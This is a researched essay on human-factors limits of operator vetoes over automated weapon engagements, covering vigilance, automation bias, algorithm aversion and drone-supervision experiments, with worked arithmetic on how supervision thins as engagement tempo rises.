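Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements and one of them is wrong. A good operator cancels 80 per cent of wrong engagements and only 5 per cent of correct ones. On average, that operator makes 0.8 correct vetoes (80 per cent of 1) and 4.95 false vetoes (5 per cent of 99). Only about 14 per cent of the vetoes are right, and the rest let a real threat through. False vetoes outnumber correct ones because 99 of the 100 engagements are correct.

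An operator who learns the outcomes will conclude that their own doubts are usually mistaken. They are also more likely to learn about their false vetoes than their correct ones. After a false veto, the incoming missile may hit something and everybody knows about it, but when a correct veto lets an aircraft fly on, the crew may never find out that it was friendly.

The natural response is to demand more evidence. Signal detection theory predicts the downside of doing so, assuming the operator's ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones stays the same (here d′ is about 2.5). The table scales the example up to 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

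| Share of correct engagements cancelled | Share of wrong engagements cancelled | Correct vetoes | False vetoes | Vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

Nearly three in four vetoes by an operator in the bottom row are justified, but 73 of the 100 wrong engagements still go ahead. An army that judged its operators by how often their vetoes proved right would push them towards this pattern.

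The cautious operator may be reasonable. Moving from the middle row to the top one stops about 24 more wrong engagements but lets about 396 more threats through, which is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement does at least 17 times as much harm as a missed threat. The only way to improve both columns at once is to make wrong proposals easier to recognize, for instance by giving the operator information that the weapon's software did not produce.

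The example also assumes that the operator judges each proposal without relying on the computer. Experiments on automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence, suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

### Boredom in the drone control room

Drone crews spend long periods with almost nothing to do. In a US Air Force study from 2006, 92 per cent of the Predator drone crew members surveyed reported moderate to total boredom.

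Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, recreated those conditions. Volunteers supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software planned the vehicles' work, not always well, and needed the operator's help only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. The researchers filmed the participants and classed them as attentive, dividing their attention or distracted. On average, they were distracted for almost half the session.

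Distraction did not always lead to poor performance. The best performer paid full or partial attention for most of the session, but the runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it and scored only 1 per cent lower. The runner-up looked back at the screen at regular intervals and caught most of the important events.

Periodic checking worked in the simulation because the tasks allowed some delay. A 10-second veto window can open and close between two glances. Even with an alarm, a distracted operator starts late. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take over a car, and if the same delay applied in the 10-second example, the share of responses in time would fall from 0.80 to about 0.70. The volunteers in the simulation also had no lives to protect and no commander in the room. Real crews have stronger reasons to watch, but the Predator crews were still bored.

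### Does the decline appear in real work?

Critics of vigilance research have long objected that laboratory tasks are unlike any job. The participants are often students, the signals mean nothing, and the sessions last an hour or two. Teichner noted that the decrement occurs mostly in the simplest situations, which suggests that a busy radar display might be safer than a clock face.

The best evidence for the objection comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in ordinary clinical practice. Just under 1 per cent of the women had a cancer that the experts found, so the targets were about as rare as the wrong engagements in the example above. As the experts worked through a batch, they became faster and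 raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly.

For *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez followed airport screeners at work for four months, using fictitious weapons that a computer added to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners missed more of these weapons on long shifts with heavy traffic, and their performance began to decline within the first 10 minutes of those shifts.

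Pace is a plausible reason for the difference. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, while a queue of passengers puts pressure on the screener to hurry. A weapon operator has less control over the pace than either, because incoming missiles set it and in quiet periods there may be nothing to look at. So the mammogram results show that the decrement is not inevitable, but they give little reassurance about air defence. The wartime radar operators are a closer match, and they did miss more submarines as their watches went on.

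### What keeps people watching

Breaks work well. In Mackworth's tests, a half-hour rest after the first half-hour restored performance completely. The US Army tested shorter breaks on about 600 National Guard trainees at its air-defence base at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 14 experiments that Bergum and Lehr (1963) describe in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, four a second, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light. That happened 24 times an hour in some experiments and 6 times in others, or once in every 600 or 2,400 lamps. Trainees who watched for 90 minutes without a break got markedly worse, while those who had two 10-minute rests stayed at an almost constant high level, whether signals were frequent or rare. However, the trainees were inexperienced and had no weapon to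 supervise.

Even short interruptions can help. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. European Union rules apply the same principle to airport staff who review a steady flow of X-ray images. They should normally stop after 20 minutes and do something else for at least 10.

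Bergum and Lehr also found that pairs who could talk to each other about the signals kept detecting them at a high rate for the full 90 minutes. Part of this gain came from scoring each pair jointly, since two people who each catch 75 per cent of signals independently will together catch about 94 per cent. Trainees who shared a booth but could not discuss the signals declined much like those working alone, and the two people in a booth tended to do well or badly together, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77. A second crew member therefore adds less than the joint calculation suggests if both people are bored in the same way. Letting pairs talk and having an officer supervise were the two measures that worked best.

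Airports also insert test targets, a practice called threat image projection. Software adds a fictional gun or bomb to the image of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. This makes targets less rare and gives the screener feedback, which on its own reduced the decrement in Mackworth's tests. The practice probably helps. In the 2013 study, the 125 newly trained screeners did better on low-prevalence bags after a run in which half the bags contained a threat and they got feedback on each answer than they had before that run. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several older experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare.

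Test targets would also change what operators learn from their vetoes, because more of those vetoes would be right. If an exercise added 10 planted errors to the 100 proposals in the example, the same operator would make 8.8 correct vetoes and 4.95 false ones, so 64 per cent would be right instead of 14 per cent. For the lesson to carry over to real operations, the planted errors must look like real ones, for example an airliner on an ordinary climb that the software has labelled as hostile. Crews trained on crude errors would learn to catch only crude errors. Planting errors during live operations is also much riskier than at an airport, because a crew might fire at a simulated track or dismiss a real friendly aircraft as a test.

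In air defence, shorter watches carry a risk of their own because each change of shift brings in an operator who has not followed the tracks on the screen. Having the relief sit beside the outgoing operator for several minutes before taking over would reduce that risk but require more staff.

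## When the computer is wrong: experiments on automation bias, 1999 to 2026

An operator with a veto sees the computer's conclusion before reaching their own. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people accept such a conclusion when it is wrong. They distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated recommendation. Letting a weapon fire on a friendly aircraft resembles a commission error, except that under management by exception the operator makes the error by doing nothing.

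### A simulated cockpit with a fallible assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the industry as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each worked at a screen divided into four parts. In one they used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another they watched their aircraft cross a map and pressed a button whenever it passed a waypoint. In the third they watched gauges and pressed a button when a needle entered a red zone. For half the students, the fourth part held an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to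 them.

Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes. For the aided group, the aid stayed silent at six real events and displayed a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told this group that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Checking them would have shown the students what to do.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
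|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None displayed |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These percentages are shares of events, not of people. Only one student in the aided group made no commission errors, and 23 per cent of the group followed all six wrong instructions.

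Four of the six unannounced events were on the gauges, which returned to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded, so for those events the students had something very like a 10-second veto window. The unaided group hardly ever missed one, even while steering, so 10 seconds was long enough to notice a problem and press a button. The aided group had the same gauges and the same time, but their errors came from where they were looking, and a longer window might not have helped much.

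The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was about 94 per cent. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, though among only 39 people. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both types.

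The aid still raised the overall score, with about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, an aid like this would improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. If a human error on the events where the aid failed did ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the limit would be about one in forty. Automation can therefore improve an army's air defence on average and still leave a serious problem with the remaining errors.

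These students resisted wrong instructions 35 per cent of the time. If weapon operators resisted wrong proposals at the same rate, the ceiling set by attention and judgement in the earlier 10-second example would drop from 0.56 to 0.35, and the chance of stopping a wrong engagement would drop from 0.45 to 0.28. Students earning course credit have less reason to be careful than a missile crew, but pilots made the same kinds of error in a companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center, so experience does not remove them.

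### Failing to look

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never check it, or because they check it and believe the computer anyway. People who don't check need the contrary evidence put in front of them, but those who check and discount it need a reason to trust it more.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios that put both sources in plain view. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was and had to decide which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also produced averages close to zero. Skitka concluded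 that people in the simulated cockpit had failed to check, rather than checked and dismissed what they saw.

This evidence is indirect because written scenarios have no time pressure or competing tasks. It also applies only partly to a veto, since a weapon operator's display may show nothing that contradicts the computer.

In the car and reactor scenarios, when one source called for stopping the car or shutting down the reactor and the other indicated that all was well, people leaned towards the source that called for action. In the reactor scenario, this preference was stronger when doing nothing could release radioactivity. The result is hard to apply to weapons because cancelling a launch and shooting at an apparent missile are both actions, and the danger of doing nothing about a missile is vivid. An operator with this preference might feel that letting the launch proceed is the active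 choice, even though it requires no movement.

In another experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students who flew the same simulation alone or in pairs. Some learned in the usual training that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must check them, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

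Neither the order to check nor the on-screen prompt reduced errors. A second crew member didn't help either, although the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, which may have kept them from watching closely. Teaching people about the errors did help. That group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but it missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. An army that relies on ordering operators to verify each engagement is therefore relying on a measure that did not reduce errors here.

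### Ranked lists for Tomahawk missiles

Mary Cummings showed that a computer can influence a choice without making it. Her task was based on the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Participants chose which of several airborne missiles to send to a new target. Some worked from a list the computer had ranked, and others from an unranked list.

People decided faster with the ranked list but made more errors when the ranking was wrong. The human makes the final choice with either list, and the two are only about one step apart on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The unranked list narrows the options (level 3), and the ranked list in effect suggests an answer (level 4).

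The remedy is to have the software remove the missiles that cannot do the job and let the operator compare the rest. This is somewhat slower, but it keeps the operator thinking about the options. A veto does not allow this compromise, because the computer has already chosen by the time the window opens and the operator sees only that choice.

### Why a reliable system is harder to correct

A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes this finding.

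Part of the explanation, similar to the prevalence effect, is that people who almost never find an error check less. An aid that fails now and then gives them a reason to keep checking.

The other part is arithmetic, because the more reliable the system is, the stronger the evidence a person needs to conclude that it is wrong. Suppose an operator notices that a target is following a civil air route, which is 20 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. The table gives the chance that the proposal is wrong, given this evidence.

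| Share of the system's proposals that are right | Chance that this one is wrong |
|---|---|
| 94% | 56% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

At the earlier 9 per cent threshold for an aircraft that might be a full airliner, this clue justifies a veto if the system is right 99 per cent of the time, but not if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In the second case, an operator who lets the launch proceed is reasoning correctly but will sometimes destroy an airliner.

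Deferring to a computer is therefore not always automation bias. It was for Skitka's students, who could have checked the computer against gauges that were always right, but weapon operators rarely have such an instrument.

The calculation also assumes that the system's mistakes are spread evenly, which they usually aren't. A system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time overall might be right only 90 per cent of the time near a busy air route or when a friendly aircraft's IFF equipment has failed. The operator should use the figure for the situation at hand, but can do so only if someone has measured it and told the crew.

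### Friend or foe: surveys and simulated strikes

Most studies of automation bias have involved pilots, clinicians or students doing civilian tasks. Three recent ones asked people to identify military targets.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then classified ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described its source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

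Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the predicted rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

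Two features of the study weaken that interpretation. The 16, 20 and 25 per cent figures combine changes towards right answers with changes towards wrong ones. The task was also very hard for the public. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

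Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
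| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all rounds analysed) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of rounds with wrong advice, estimated by a statistical model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right (share of all rounds analysed) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it counts only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower for cadets than for the public.

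The cadets did better largely because they were better at recognizing aircraft. Practice scores suggest that they would start with the right answer in about 77 per cent of rounds and abandon it for wrong advice in about 8 per cent of rounds, leaving 69 per cent right. The same calculation for the public gives 34 per cent. Of the 35-point difference, 25 points come from skill at the task and 10 from resisting bad advice. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and the later ones did, but it suggests that training crews to recognize aircraft may prevent more wrong engagements than warning them about automation bias.

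Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Fewer than half the cadets they contacted took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, before the spread of AI chatbots. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Trusting a tested source more is sensible if the description is true. But armies normally field a weapon only after extensive testing, so its crew will start with the description that made the cadets more trusting.

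*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

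Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random, although the robot did describe itself as fallible. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about firing in 61.9 per cent. Their initial accuracy of 72.1 per cent fell to 53.8 per cent in those cases. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed their decisions in most disagreements, and trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

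A reversal rate near 60 per cent is less irrational than it looks. When two equally good observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, so a person who thinks the robot is about as good as they are could reasonably switch half the time. Participants rated the robot as quite intelligent, and those who rated it higher switched more. They also switched more when they were unsure. Average confidence in the first answer was 49 per cent among those who reversed it and 66 per cent among those who kept it despite the robot's disagreement.

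The participants had no way to check the robot because they could not look again at the marked images. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people neglect evidence, but a fair model of a crew whose only information comes from the weapon. Such a crew would not know whether the system was performing well that day, and the experiment shows how much accuracy people can lose by guessing wrong.

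### Rejecting a computer that is right

People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement even with evidence that the algorithm is better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

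In air defence, algorithm aversion leads to false vetoes. It can also cause a wrong engagement when the crew do not believe computer data indicating that an aircraft is harmless. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from their combat system.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both their samples, at about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the participant was right, the AI agreed and the participant kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues say that they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and the advice came from an AI in about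 four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 rounds. The analysis includes 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the analysis includes 1,592.

In the study, the cadets changed their answers less often than the public, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They resisted wrong advice but also ignored some that was right. Kahn and colleagues point out that a participant who keeps an answer may be confident in it without distrusting the algorithm.

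Aversion to machine advice seems to depend on the question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following its advice blindly, but these are people's own accounts of their reasoning. Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who changed their minds in most disagreements, were answering a factual question about what an image had contained. A weapon operator identifying an aircraft is also answering a mainly factual question. The moral judgement about whether to shoot then depends on that identification, which people seem much readier to leave to the computer.

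Crews can also swing from trust to distrust. A crew that has just seen its system propose an attack on a friendly aircraft has good reason to doubt the next proposal, which may be to shoot down a real missile. The experiments on target identification can't show this shift, because participants never learned during the test whether the advice was right.

### Does time pressure make people trust the machine more?

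The evidence is mixed on whether a short veto window, which leaves people less time to check the computer, could make them rely on it more. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite 2008 work by Rice and colleagues that found greater dependence on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey that found less. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task.

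In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. Half the images in each session had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right the first time was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI overall. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

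Some of the 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency, because experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and a person who repeats the task after two weeks may give a different answer even without a computer's help. The finding about the size of the errors is more informative for weapons, but it is hard to apply directly because an estimate can be wrong by degrees, while an engagement either goes ahead or does not.

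The results may conflict because reading the computer's answer is quicker than doing the task in some experiments but not in others. People in a hurry will take the answer when it is quicker, but they may skip it when they can judge at a glance and the advice is one more thing to read. Reading the answer is quicker for a pathologist estimating thousands of cells, and for an operator who would have to reconstruct a track's history to challenge a proposal.

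The dispute over whether time pressure makes operators rely more on the computer matters less for a veto, because the weapon fires if the operator trusts the computer or distrusts it but runs out of time. Greater reliance under pressure would make a mistaken attack more likely, but lower reliance would help only if the operator also decided before the window closed.

None of the target-identification studies tested this. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents and the West Point cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, but that limit applied to their own identification, before any advice appeared. The harder rounds not only gave less time but also hid more of the aircraft. Respondents changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in those rounds, and it is impossible to tell from the design how much of that was due to time. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no time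 limit.

Participants in these studies also had nothing else to do while they decided, unlike the students with the joystick and the operators in experiments where one person supervises several drones. None of the studies recruited experienced air-defence crews. The cadets came closest, but most had yet to serve in a unit.

In all three studies, participants also chose an answer before they saw the advice, so a disagreement was obvious and they had an answer to defend. A weapon operator sees the computer's classification from the start and may never form a separate opinion. People in these studies may therefore have followed wrong advice less often than a crew watching a real display would, although no experiment here measures the difference.

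## One operator, four drones: veto-based control as the pace rises

People in the target-identification studies judged one picture at a time, but a crew facing a raid may have several engagements open at once, each with its own veto window, and other work to do in between. An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) more closely resembled that situation.

### Thirty seconds to stop an attack

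In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) put each of 12 people in charge of four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 were US Air Force officers or officer trainees, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated a military drone. They trained for 90 minutes to two hours.

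Each session lasted 30 minutes and contained 19 targets, each with a fixed attack time. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operator rerouted them when the plan changed, kept them away from enemy defences and answered a commander's questions in a chat window. Everyone did a slow session with 7 changes of plan and a fast one with 13, some less than a minute apart. Three people worked in each of four modes.

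| Mode | Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed targets and times in a table |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | Also marked busy periods ahead and suggested which attacks to postpone |
| Super active | 6 | Armed and fired by itself unless the operator cancelled |

In the first three modes, the operator had to order each drone to arm and then to fire. In the fourth, management by exception, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before each arming (yellow) and each firing (red). It showed the target and a countdown, and the operator could use it to cancel the action. With 19 targets, that made about 38 boxes in half an hour, or slightly more than one a minute.

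Sometimes headquarters withdrew a target. A red message then appeared in the chat window with a warning sound, and any later attack on that target counted as an error. This veto was easier than a weapon crew's because a human commander told the operators which attack was wrong, but they still had to find the right drone and cancel in time.

### One wrong attack, then seven

Exception mode had the best performance score overall. In the fast session, its operators scored significantly higher than those in active mode, but not significantly higher than those in manual or passive mode.

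The score also depends on how heavily Mitchell and colleagues penalized mistakes. Destroying an average target earned 45 points and destroying a withdrawn one lost 45, so one extra correct attack made up for one wrong attack. A commander who thought that hitting a friendly unit was ten times worse than missing a target would need a different score, and might rank the modes differently.

Together, the 12 operators destroyed one withdrawn target in the slow session and seven in the fast one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the test compared the number of errors rather than the error rate. Each operator nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the slow session and three in the fast one, so the error rates were about 4 per cent and 19 per cent. If pace had no effect on the error rate, at least seven of the eight errors would still fall in the fast session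 about one time in nine. The result suggests that a faster pace weakens supervision, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

Wrong attacks did not differ significantly between the four modes (p = 0.878). Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that exception mode "had a greater number of catastrophic events". Operators in that mode made more wrong attacks than those in passive and active modes, but manual operators made the most. Eight errors spread over four groups of three people are too few to rank the modes on safety.

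Mitchell and colleagues attribute the errors in exception mode to complacency, meaning that operators let the computer fire without watching it closely. That may be right, but it can't explain the manual operators' errors, since they gave every firing order themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that those errors came from heavy workload or a habitual pattern of scanning the screens.

The three operators in exception mode correctly cancelled 13 attacks in total. If each met the nominal five withdrawn targets, that is 13 out of 15, or about 87 per cent. This figure is rough because the number of chances to cancel varied with how each session went. It is one of the few measured success rates for a veto over simulated weapons, and it applies to a case where somebody else had already done the diagnosis.

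The operators used the countdown box for only 5 of the 13 cancellations. In the other 8 they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not clicking blindly. Deleting the target was also safer, because the operator didn't have to catch a box later while doing something else. An operator who can act on a doubt before the proposal appears has more time than the official veto window allows, and weapon designers could design for such early cancellations.

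### Most of the delay came from not knowing

Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones waited for the operator and sorted the waiting by cause. A drone counted as waiting whenever it needed the operator's help, for example while it circled over a target ready to fire or flew through a danger area.

| Cause of the waiting | Slow session | Fast session |
|---|---|---|
| Operator did not realize the drone needed attention | 63% | 72% |
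| Operator was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% |
| Operator was already dealing with the drone | 32% | 17% |

The rise from 63 to 72 per cent was not statistically significant, but the rise in the second row was. Operators whose drones waited longest because of unawareness had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.89). The correlation for waiting in a queue was −0.59. The large share in the first row may come partly from the method, since Mitchell and colleagues put a delay there whenever it did not fit the other two causes.

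In the fast session some operators became overloaded and coped in different ways. One left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets, but the operator kept two of the others on schedule. Another tried to manage all four drones and missed deadlines with every one, then did much better after giving up on one of them.

Giving up on a drone was a sensible way to cope when the drone would circle until it got an order. In exception mode, an abandoned drone flies to its next target and fires, so an overloaded supervisor who concentrates on three of the four drones has in effect given up the veto over the fourth.

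Exception mode reduced the total waiting time because firing no longer depended on an operator remembering to order it. But it freed less attention than one might expect. Operators in exception mode took about as long on average to answer the commander's questions as manual operators, who ordered every shot. Mitchell and colleagues think the exception-mode operators had to work harder to keep track of events they were not controlling.

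### Consent against exception

Mitchell and colleagues had expected a middle level of automation to work best, partly because of an experiment by Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002). Its 12 participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by consent or by exception, with a decision aid that was right 95 or 100 per cent of the time. They performed clearly better with management by consent than with the other two methods.

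The MIT experiment did not repeat that finding, and its active mode came last on most measures. But the two experiments tested different things, since the computer in the active mode suggested postponing attacks to spread out the work and did not ask for approval to fire. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, management by consent, because they considered it similar to the levels they tested. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether a weapon crew should work by consent or by exception.

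The active mode failed for a different reason, which also matters for a veto. With t seconds left before the deadline, headquarters granted a request to postpone with probability 1 − e^(−t/450). A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86 per cent chance, and one made a minute ahead had a 12 per cent chance. Operators knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but not by how much, and they often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. The display also marked problems far in the future, which tempted them to repair the whole schedule at once. Adding warnings to a weapon operator's screen could backfire in the same way if each warning takes attention from a proposal that is about to launch.

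Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, found that pilots can miss conflicts even when the automation needs their consent to act. The 30 Boeing 757 pilots discussed earlier had the most trouble when the conflict lay in how the flight computers carried out a clearance rather than in the clearance itself. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting what it will do next.

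Olson describes how some airliner flight computers, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, also delete the altitude restrictions for the old approach. Pilots check that the new runway is there and often don't notice that the restrictions are gone. A weapon operator who expects one engagement and gets two could similarly check the first and overlook the second.

Consent still gives the operator more control when the pace rises, because unreviewed proposals wait instead of launching.

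### How many weapons can one person supervise?

The usual estimate of an operator's capacity comes from research on robots. Let NT be the neglect time, meaning how long a vehicle can work well without attention, and IT the interaction time, meaning how long the operator needs to attend to it. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated the number of vehicles that one person can handle as

N = NT / IT + 1

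If each drone works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, N = 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. Mitchell and colleagues add the time drones spend waiting for the operator to the denominator. If each drone also waits 20 seconds on average, N falls to 60 / (10 + 20) + 1 = 3.

In experiments, operators have managed more vehicles when the work was simpler. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in which operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles, the weapon in the ranked-list experiment. New targets appeared every two or four minutes. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly at 16 missiles at either pace. Studies of air traffic controllers have found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft.

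But these figures don't give a limit for a veto. Sixteen is the number of missiles one person supervised in flight, and even at the faster pace a new target appeared only once every two minutes. An air-defence crew might see several proposals in that time. Those missiles also needed instructions, whereas a weapon that fires by default needs no input from its operator until it makes a mistake.

*Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) measured something closer to the time a decision takes. Twelve men who worked at a US Air Force base supervised 4, 8 or 16 simulated munitions that searched an area for ground targets and attacked them. The operators matched targets on a map with photographs on a poster, assigned munitions to the targets and then authorized the attack. In one condition, software planned the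 flight paths so that all the munitions struck together. In the other, the operators timed the attacks by hand.

| Munitions | Planning time with software | Per munition | Planning time by hand | Per munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5 s | 5.6 s | 39.4 s | 9.9 s |
| 8 | 36.0 s | 4.5 s | 61.3 s | 7.7 s |
| 16 | 70.2 s | 4.4 s | 105.2 s | 6.6 s |

Planning time, measured from the first selection of a target to the authorization, roughly tripled as the number of munitions rose from 4 to 16, while the time per munition fell. Accuracy remained good. Participants made only two false alarms in the whole experiment, and the method of control did not affect how many high-priority targets they attacked.

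With more munitions to assign, they took longer, and they could keep their accuracy because nothing forced them to finish sooner. A veto window does not lengthen when there are more proposals, so an operator with twice as many has to spend less time on each or leave some unreviewed.

### How many proposals get a review?

A simple model shows how quickly supervision thins out as the engagement tempo rises. Suppose the operator takes T seconds to review a proposal and cannot look at any other in the meantime. Proposals that arrive during the review launch without one. After finishing, the operator takes the next proposal that appears. If r proposals arrive per second on average, then r × T of them arrive during each review, and the operator reviews one out of every 1 + r × T:

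Reviewed share = 1 / (1 + r × T)

The table uses a review time of 10 seconds. Its last column is the reviewed share multiplied by 0.45, the chance of a successful veto that the veto formula gave for a 10-second window.

| Engagement tempo | Reviewed share | Most that anyone could review at 10 s each | Chance of stopping a wrong engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 86% | 100% | 0.39 |
| 6 a minute | 50% | 100% | 0.22 |
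| 12 a minute | 33% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 30 a minute | 17% | 20% | 0.07 |

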